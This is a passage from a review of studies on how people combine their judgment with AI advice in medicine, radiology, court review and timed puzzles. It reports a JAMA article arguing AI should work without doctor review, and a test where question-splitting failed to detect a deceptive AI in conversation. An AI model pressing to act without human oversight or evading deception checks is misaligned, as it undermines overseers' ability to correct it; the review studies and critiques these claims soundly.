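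The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Twelve of the 19 points are for listing evidence, and a doctor with an hour for six cases may write down less than she knows, while GPT-4 can list every relevant finding in seconds. Part of its lead may therefore come from writing fuller answers rather than from diagnosing better.

Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to the custom software, since GPT-4's own median was about the same in both trials. This is plausible because their procedure made every doctor enter the full case and receive a structured analysis, so nobody could miss a good answer by asking a poor question. But the two trials differed in other ways. In the 2023 trial, 8 of the 50 doctors had never used such a model and 6 had used one only once, while only 6 of the 70 in the later trial had never used one. Only the earlier trial had a real control group. Confirming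 the explanation would require randomly assigning doctors to the custom software or the ordinary chatbot.

### Choosing the treatment

Diagnosis is only part of a medical plan. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided what to do next for five patients as details of each case emerged. The best choice can depend as much on a patient's circumstances as on the disease. For a patient with a two-centimetre lump in the lung, the best plan might be an immediate biopsy if he is unlikely to come back, or a series of scans if he has a short time to live for other reasons.

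Half the doctors had GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and this time it helped. They averaged 43.0%, against 35.7% for the doctors without it. Adjusting for differences among doctors and cases reduced the gap to 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The doctors who used it also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Those two minutes might have helped by themselves, because questioning a chatbot also gives a doctor more time to think. The researchers estimated that each extra minute was associated with 0.6 more points, and after adjusting for time, they still found a 5.4-point advantage from having GPT-4. They suggest that a future trial should include a group that pauses to reconsider without any AI. Such a group would also have been useful in the trial by Everett and colleagues, because without one, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 75% to 82% came from reconsidering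 the case.

Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the advantage further, to 3.7 points. The graders gave credit for good suggestions and took nothing off for bad ones, so copying in everything the AI proposed couldn't lower a doctor's score. A separate rating of possible harm is somewhat reassuring, since graders judged that 7.7% of the responses from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, against 7.5% of the others. The AI seems to have added good ideas without making the plans noticeably safer.

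### Warning doctors about bad advice

The AI's mistakes in these three trials were unplanned, but a research team in Lahore deliberately planted errors in the AI's advice to find out how many doctors would accept them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six invented cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received sound recommendations, and the other received some with serious errors. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, and about 70% chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The second group still scored about 14 points lower, so training and free choice evidently didn't protect them.

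The team then tested a warning system in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without the warnings. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The system showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and gave each recommendation a green, amber or red light and an accuracy rating, averaged from the ratings of three AI models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

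Besides reminding doctors to be careful, the lights provide a second opinion from three other models and direct the doctor's effort to the cases where she needs it most. Qazi and colleagues tested the lights together with the general accuracy figure, so nobody knows whether either would work alone. The planted errors may also make the system look more reliable than it is. Another model has a fair chance of recognising a mistake that a researcher inserts, but a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a weakness that the other models share, in which case the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

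Whether a warning helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half the recommendations in this trial were flawed, so suspicion usually helped. As an invented example, suppose a warning cuts overreliance from 50% to 30% but raises underreliance from 4% to 8%, because doctors grow more suspicious of all advice. Under the team accuracy formula given earlier, the doctors' accuracy rises 8 percentage points if the AI is right half the time but falls nearly 3 if it is right 95% of the time. The warning does harm whenever the AI is right more than about 83% of the time. Accurate lights could avoid this by making doctors suspicious only of bad advice, so a hospital would need to know how often the lights are wrong before installing them.

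### Whether doctors make the AI worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in the August issue of the medical journal JAMA, draws on this literature to argue that AI working alone is likely to surpass both doctors and doctors with AI at tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. It argues that having humans correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". It predicts that by 2030 AI will be ready to work without a doctor in some kinds of care and perhaps many.

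Their argument starts from the claim that AI already matches or beats doctors on these tasks. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) explains, they then cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where the people were better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI was better. The article gives two reasons to expect the same in medicine. Experts tend to override advice from algorithms even when they know it is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it.

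The trials above support this less clearly than one famous figure suggests.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, treatment (averages) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, human-first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

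Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a critical summary of the JAMA article, notes that the article's evidence includes the comparison of 92% with 76%. That comparison is the weakest test of whether reviewing an AI's answer makes it worse, because the doctors weren't reviewing the answers that scored 92%. In the later trial, the AI-first doctors saw a full analysis from the AI and averaged two points below the AI's own score. That result is compatible with a small loss, no loss, or a small gain from human review. The study by Wu and colleagues supports the article more strongly, because its physicians left out good recommendations that their assistant had given them.

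None of these trials shows doctors with AI clearly outperforming the AI alone, which counts against the expectation that human review improves accuracy. But average scores over five or six cases are a poor measure of a safety check. A doctor who makes a hundred good plans slightly worse but stops one fatal prescription lowers the average score and may still be worth having. To find out whether doctors catch such rare errors, researchers would need thousands of cases and a score that gives severe harm heavy weight.

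epocrates also objects that the article treats old evidence unevenly. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on GPT-4 themselves. There is a partial defence. If models keep improving, a win by an old model probably still holds, whereas a loss may not. That works for comparisons between AI and doctors. It works less well for comparisons between AI alone and AI with a doctor, because doctors' habits and the software change along with the models.

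Some of the comparisons are also unfair to doctors. In one, according to Medical Economics, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the article's four authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated patients and that radiology is an exception, because AI hasn't reliably beaten doctors there.

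In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a physician's response to the article, Ranji questions the scores. Hospitals have learned over decades that improving a measurable step doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to distrust scores on written cases, but it doesn't favour the doctors. The Kenyan clinicians were working with AI, so the result is also disappointing for the combination of clinicians and AI, which Ranji wants tested before anyone replaces it.

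John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many patients surely wouldn't, and that is a reason to keep a doctor involved, but their preference doesn't show that a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

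### What better models may change

The trials by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, as did the trial on treatment decisions. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, including some newer than the ChatGPT-5.1 used in the warning trial, so the scores for AI alone are the results most likely to be out of date. GPT-4 already earned about 90% of the points on the six diagnostic cases, so a newer model can't improve much on them, and researchers will need harder cases to learn anything about whether the doctor or the AI should judge first.

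The case for showing doctors the AI's diagnosis first probably gets stronger as models improve, because anchoring on a diagnosis does less harm the more often it is right. But a doctor who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one. The two trials with planted errors can't show how large this effect is, because doctors saw at most six cases and had little time to become complacent.

A newer model may copy the doctor less if it is better at following an instruction to think independently, or it may copy the doctor more if it has a stronger tendency to agree.

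In a real consultation, it may not be clear whether the doctor or the AI judged first. The trials presented a complete case or released it in fixed stages, but a doctor seeing a patient decides what to ask as she goes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised study of software that listens to the conversation and makes suggestions while the doctor is still gathering information. A suggestion at that stage can change which questions she asks. If the software proposes a bladder infection in the first minute and she never asks about fever, the record she later checks the diagnosis against will not mention fever.

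## Image readers, and whether people should see the AI's answer at all

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors gave their own diagnoses before reading the AI's analysis. That analysis had partly copied their diagnoses, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of the order. Software that reads X-rays avoids this problem because its only input is the image, so its answer is the same whatever the radiologist has already written. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, used software of this kind to compare the AI-first and human-first workflows.

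### Forty X-rays of dogs

Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs. For every image they marked 33 possible findings as present or absent and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged those with a score of 60% or more. Eleven radiologists worked AI-first, with the scores and flags on the screen from the start. The other eight worked human-first, marking all the findings before clicking a button to reveal the AI's answers. They could then revise their own.

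Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the image earlier had reported it. They deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed, so some of the "correct" answers are debatable.

The AI-first readers followed the flags more closely. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 71% of the time, against 65% for the human-first readers. The triangle itself seems to have had an effect. A finding with a score of 59% is much like one with 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. AI-first readers marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it. For human-first readers, the figures were 25% and 40%.

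The two groups differed little on findings that call for urgent care. AI-first readers marked 67% of the flagged urgent findings as present, and human-first readers marked 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers decided to separate findings by urgency only after seeing their results. Still, it's plausible that radiologists look harder for something that could kill the animal and rely on the flag for something minor.

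### More discerning, or more stubborn

A more discerning reader rejects more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this discernment on the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute.

| Workflow | Readers' accuracy when the AI was right | Readers' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 96% | 62% |
| Human-first | 94% | 66% |

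The human-first readers agreed less with the AI in both columns, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers. On these figures, the AI-first order gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it's wrong, so it does better overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With so few readers, however, neither difference is reliable. Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first readers, 90% for human-first readers and 94% for the AI alone. This isn't very informative either, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, and a reader who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

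The eight human-first readers seem to have been stubborn. After seeing the AI's answers, they changed only 70 of their own 10,560, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's, so their final answers were almost the same as if they had never seen the AI's. The doctors in the diagnosis trial changed their minds more readily, perhaps because they read an argued analysis and could question it, while the image readers saw a red triangle with no explanation. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that reopening a finished case takes mental effort.

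Seeing the AI's answer first did make readers more alert to disagreement. When AI-first readers reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, against 6% for human-first readers. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When they agreed with the AI, they wanted a colleague's opinion less often than human-first readers did. These requests were rare and hypothetical, and some radiologists never made any, so the percentages are rough. But asking a colleague is a sensible response to a disagreement, and the human-first order seems to have made it less likely.

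Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording an answer first didn't measurably slow readers down. It did feel slower, as human-first readers rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while AI-first readers rated it 4.2. Neither group had a time limit, unlike the puzzle solvers in other researchers' tests of the two orders.

### What the AI and the patient's history each add

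If human-first readers ignore the AI and AI-first readers follow some of its mistakes, showing them its answer may not help at all. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on 227 professional radiologists, using chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the image alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored these answers against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

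The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray but was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions didn't significantly improve their average performance, and it made them about 4% slower. Access to the clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%, a modest gain that shows people can have useful information the AI lacks.

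The radiologists' probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it gave a middling probability such as 40%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The predictions also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without them and hurt those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

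Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own. They use a model based on odds, where a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(*L*) + *d* · log(her own odds).

Here *L* is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. If a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% and the AI's prediction should multiply her odds by eight, she should end at 67%, but with these weights she ends at about 34%. The authors call this underweighting automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

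Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist worse off, because she still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from treating the AI's opinion as independent of hers when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that is a reason for more suspicion. But suppose the radiologist has already noticed the cloudy patch behind the AI's score and put the chance at 50%. The AI's score is lower than hers, which may be a reason to lower her own. If she counts the 30% as new evidence, she raises it instead.

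The researchers estimate that ignoring this overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings, seeing the AI's prediction did make the answers worse. These are averages over radiologists who differed widely, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

### Giving each case to the person or the AI

Because radiologists combined the AI's opinion with their own so badly, Agarwal and colleagues considered keeping the two apart. They used the AI's prediction to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist who sees the prediction, or a radiologist who doesn't. The best choice minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and the radiologist's time, which they priced at $10 a case.

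The main calculation concerns airspace opacity, a white area on the X-ray where something other than air fills part of the lung. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI does better alone than a radiologist who can see its prediction when it predicts with high confidence that nothing is wrong, but radiologists do better without seeing the prediction when it is uncertain.

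This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and nobody has tried it in a working radiology service. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about might read them differently. The calculation also handles one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several, and the AI might be confident about one and unsure about another. The advice to hide the AI's prediction depends on radiologists making mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they could learn to combine it correctly, the best policy would show them the prediction far more often.

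### Merging independent answers

Independent combination also hides the AI's answer from the person, but it uses both answers on every case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple version in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without seeing the AI's advice, and the majority answer is used. At least one person has therefore chosen every final answer, which isn't true if the AI decides some cases alone.

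Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If all the errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the merged answer is right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and two people outvote it. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second person agrees with the AI.

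Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, on 100 X-rays that either show a fracture or don't. The table compares the merging rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person answers, sees the AI's advice and decides. It assumes this person behaves like the average advised person in Berger and colleagues' data, who kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

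| First person | AI | X-rays | Right with advice | Right with merging, independent errors | Right with merging, realistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **86** | **81** |

Merging does better because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. When the AI is right and the first person is wrong, the second person usually sides with the AI, while a first person shown the AI's advice usually sticks to the mistake. Merging gets some cases wrong where the AI is wrong, but there are fewer of those.

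The last column is lower because people find the same cases hard. In the real data, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Assuming independence would therefore have made the rule look much better than it is.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets, with about 41,800 answers from 1,229 people. Some were specialists judging skin lesions or colonoscopy videos, and others were ordinary people judging deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews or the chance that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had answered without advice. Merging answers this way did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45.

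To achieve this gain, a second person had to answer in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about a third on average. That is roughly seven extra answers for each additional correct decision. At the $10 a case that Agarwal and colleagues use, each additional correct decision costs about $75, which would be cheap for a suspected melanoma but far too expensive for a beer review, one of the datasets. The comparison also somewhat favours merging, because the advised people worked alone. Letting them call in a colleague after disagreeing with the AI might close part of the gap.

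### When merging fails

The rule overturns the AI only when two people independently agree against it. It therefore beats the AI alone only if two agreeing people are more trustworthy than the AI. With independent errors, this means that *a* has to be below

*h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

For people who are right 75% of the time, the limit is 90%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, merging lowers accuracy to about 92%. A hospital that buys a more accurate AI may therefore need more accurate people to break ties, or a different rule.

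In the extreme case, people do barely better than chance. Readers trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Merging still beat plain advice on these reviews, because people took so little of the advice. But when the advice came with an explanation, it beat merging in three of the seven versions tested on the reviews. Across all the datasets with explanations, merging was ahead in 11 of 16 comparisons.

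The second person's accuracy matters a great deal. In five datasets, the researchers could sort people by their unaided accuracy. The least accurate third did 17 points better with merging than with advice if the second person came from the most accurate third, but one point worse if the second person was as inaccurate as they were. Since most cases never reach the second person, an organisation could reserve its best experts for this role.

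Merging also doesn't catch mistakes that the person and the AI both make, because nobody looks at the case again. In the fracture example this happens five times in 100, and it would happen more often if the AI had learned from the reports of radiologists who tend to make the same mistakes as the person. Finally, the researchers combined answers that people had already given in other studies. In a working hospital, the second person would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might approach the case differently.

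### Merging whole plans

All of these datasets involve a choice between two answers. If two parties disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them is right and a third person can decide which, but this is rarely true of disagreements about plans.

Complete agreement becomes less likely as an answer gets longer. On the dog X-rays, readers agreed with the AI on about 90% of individual findings. If the disagreements were independent, a reader and the AI would agree on all 33 findings for only about 3% of images, and almost every image would need a second reader. With plans, many of the differences wouldn't be errors. If each of six steps had two equally good options, two flawless planners choosing at random would produce the same plan an average of once in 64 attempts.

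Merging step by step avoids this, but it can combine parts that don't belong together. Suppose the doctor treats the bladder infection with five days of nitrofurantoin and the AI proposes a single dose of another antibiotic, fosfomycin. Both plans are reasonable, but merging them could combine the doctor's drug with the AI's duration and produce a single dose of nitrofurantoin, which is too little.

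A third person could choose between the two whole plans, but she would need to be free to reject both, since both could be wrong. She might also overlook a step missing from both. Merging is probably safest for a plan's few yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat at all or whether the patient needs to be in hospital. The doctor could then work out the details by some other method. Berger and colleagues' results don't show how well this would work.

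### Showing two answers, or asking smaller questions

Another option is to show the person more than one AI answer and have her choose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. They gave people recruited online the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The test covered 122 questions on which the model was least confident.

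People answered 28.4% of these questions correctly without help and 38.3% with the two suggestions, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which wasn't statistically significant. They also tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Showing a second suggestion therefore doesn't guarantee that people will seriously consider it.

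Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered these, passed to a person those on which its confidence was below 80%, and then combined all the answers into a final one. This method didn't show the same gap between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but they also describe the participants as working with those answers in view, so the explanation is doubtful.

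Splitting a question into smaller ones helped with looking up facts and with questions about long texts, but it hurt badly on graduate-level science questions. Each of these results comes from only a few questions. Splitting made no difference when the task was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, because the smaller questions followed the topic of the conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about deception. Someone who checks a plan step by step can make the same mistake by approving every step without asking whether the plan serves its purpose.

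These experiments also show why it can be hard to assign each case to either the person or the AI. On the full test set of 952 questions, the best rule for choosing between them was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence didn't reliably identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues could send uncertain X-rays to radiologists because CheXpert's uncertainty was informative, which isn't true of every AI or task. The people in Xu and colleagues' study weren't experts, and specialists might have been right more often where the model was wrong.

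### Court reviewers who can check the source

People who checked debt cases for a court were faster and more accurate when they saw an AI's advice. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a trial. Someone at the court should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year to staff for this check, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages around 55 pages.

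In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment after people checked them in a hurry without AI. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the creditor should have received less.

The researchers then built an assistant that works through seven legal requirements. One requires that a sworn statement support the date of the last payment and that the creditor sued within four years of that date. For each requirement, the assistant assesses whether the file meets it, cites the supporting quotes or tables, and highlights them in the original documents. In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were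 largest for requirements that involve searching through many pages, where errors fell by as much as 62%.

The comparison with students who had no AI doesn't by itself show whether the assisted students improved on the assistant's recommendations or mostly accepted them. The students also had more time and resources than court staff. Attorneys with four minutes per case might benefit more from the time saved, or might stop opening the citations.

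The difference from the chest X-rays probably comes from what the AI gives the reviewer. A radiologist who sees "40%" can only decide how far to trust it, while a law student who sees a payment date with a highlighted quote can check whether the quote contains the date. Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant this way because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can increase overreliance, while explanations that help people verify an answer can reduce it. In the break-even formula, a good citation raises λ, because the reviewer can find in seconds a flaw that might otherwise take minutes.

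Citations help most when the assistant says something is in the file. If it wrongly reports that a document is missing, it has nothing to highlight, and the reviewer has to search for the document herself. That mistake is less dangerous for this court because it takes up a reviewer's time, while a wrong claim that the evidence is sufficient could cost a defendant part of her wages.

The list of requirements also came from the law and from people who review these cases, whereas GPT-5-mini wrote its own smaller questions and left out the one about deception. Doctors could write a similar list for a bladder infection, covering kidney function, allergies and fever, and have the AI cite the line in the patient's record that answers each item. If nobody has recorded whether the patient has a fever, the AI has no line to cite, so the doctor can see that she still has to ask.

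## Puzzle solvers working against a clock

Reviewers in a hurry, like the court attorneys with four minutes for each debt case, might rely more on the AI, or they might not have time to take in its advice at all. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asking people recruited online to act as doctors for a series of sick aliens.

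### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle gives an alien's symptoms and a set of rules that apply only to that alien. The player picks one of five medicines. In one example, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Four of the eight rules matter here, in simplified form:

- Brain fog leads to low blood pressure.
- Brain fog leads to broken bones.
- Migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers.
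- Broken bones, thirst and vomiting together call for vitamins.

Tranquilizers fit because the brain fog supplies the low blood pressure, and they account for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also fit but account for only three. The best medicine is the one that accounts for the most symptoms, so tranquilizers earn a full point, vitamins half a point, and the other three medicines nothing.

The AI recommends tranquilizers, citing low blood pressure. A player can confirm this quickly by tracing two rules, but that shows only that tranquilizers are acceptable. To know whether they are the best choice, she has to work through the other medicines too. If the AI had recommended vitamins because of the broken bones, they would have passed the same quick check.

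The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 70%. Swaroop and colleagues counted a player as overrelying on the AI whenever both gave the same wrong or inferior answer. Some players saw the AI's advice before answering (AI-first), while others answered first and could revise after seeing the advice (human-first). The rest had no AI or got a random mix of the three arrangements.

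Players under time pressure saw two clocks. One counted down the time left in the shift. The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero. Players could exceed the 60 seconds without penalty.

### What the clock changed

The second of the two experiments gives clearer evidence. Its 316 participants each played for 20 minutes, either with or without the clocks.

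| Workflow | Accuracy, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Overreliance, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI-first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

The three groups with AI help didn't differ reliably on any measure when there was no clock. With the clock, AI-first players were faster and overrelied on the AI more than the other two groups, but all three were still about equally accurate. Swaroop and colleagues analysed the timed and untimed players separately and don't report a direct test of whether the clock affected one workflow more than another, so the contrast is a little less certain than it looks in the table. Timed human-first players got a further 20 seconds to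 reconsider after their first answer.

AI-first overreliance rose by 18 points, while accuracy fell by only three. The AI's advice was wrong or inferior in 40% of puzzles, so the rise means that players followed bad advice in about 7 more puzzles out of 100. In some of those they still earned half a point, and in others they would have made a mistake of their own. Rushed players without AI scored only 51%, while the AI still scored 70%. The two groups without AI had only about 20 people each, so their scores are rough. Relying on the AI therefore made more sense for rushed players than for unhurried ones, even though it raised their overreliance rate.

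At these speeds, a rushed AI-first player would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn 22 points, while a human-first player would treat about 22 and earn 17. That is a large difference if other patients are waiting. If nobody is waiting, the 14 seconds that the human-first order adds cost only $1.17, at the $5 a minute that the break-even example uses for time pressure. With $1,000 at stake, raising accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point would cover that cost. The human-first players were two percentage points more accurate, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

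### Habits that outlasted the clock

In the first experiment, 159 people played four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift.

| Workflow | Accuracy, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Overreliance, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
| AI-first | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
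| Human-first | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Mixed | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |

Time pressure seems to have less effect here. AI-first overreliance rose by only five points, which could easily be chance. But players who started with an untimed shift behaved differently in their next untimed one, because they had worked a timed shift in between and kept up much of its pace. Because of this, Swaroop and colleagues ran the second experiment with only one condition per person.

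Practice could also explain the speed, since most people get faster at a new kind of puzzle, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. AI-first players in the second experiment who never saw a clock averaged 76 seconds per puzzle over 20 minutes. In the first experiment, AI-first players had the same total playing time but averaged 48 seconds in their untimed shifts. These were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the habit is real, a hospital can't assume that staff who rushed through a frantic morning will go back to checking carefully in a quiet afternoon.

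### Some people overrely and others don't

Swaroop and colleagues also split the players in the second experiment into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. The group that overrelied less achieved complementary performance (scoring higher than both the unaided players and the AI alone) in every workflow with AI help, with or without the clock. The group that overrelied more never achieved it.

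Part of this result follows from the definition of overreliance, which means giving a bad answer and so lowers a player's score. To address this, the researchers also sorted players by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten. The pattern held, except that the less reliant AI-first players' lead over unaided players was no longer quite significant without the clock. Overreliance in the first half of the session also predicted overreliance in the second. Swaroop and colleagues suspect an underlying personal trait, but skill could also explain this, because players who are good at these puzzles will catch more of the AI's mistakes in both halves.

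Personality questions didn't reliably identify the overreliers. (Some of the paper's statistics can't be right as printed. It reports a correlation of −0.04 between overreliance and response time as highly significant, which is impossible with 138 people.) An employer would instead have to watch what people do in cases where it knows the AI is wrong. It could create such cases by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors.

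Reliance also varies with how sure a person is about the case at hand. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict share prices from short company reports, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42% of the time if they had been unsure and 23% if they had been confident. The researchers told participants that the AI was either 51% accurate, little better than chance, or 80% accurate. Confident people switched nearly twice as often when told the higher figure (30% against 16%), but unsure people switched only slightly more often (45% against 40%).

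These differences make it hard to find one procedure that suits everyone. Among rushed players in the mixed group, those who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. Players who overrelied less were usually faster with the advice first and about as accurate. Requiring everyone to answer first would therefore slow down those who overrely less for little benefit, while always showing the advice first would lead the others to make avoidable mistakes on hard puzzles. However, each half of the mixed group had only about two dozen people, and the researchers didn't test a rule for matching workflows to people.

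Such a rule could also change how much people rely on the advice. Without time pressure, players who got AI-first advice only some of the time overrelied on it more than players who always got it. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and they didn't find it under time pressure.

### Hurrying the first answer or the last

When a person answers before seeing the AI's suggestion, a deadline can cut the time for forming that first answer or the time for reconsidering it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

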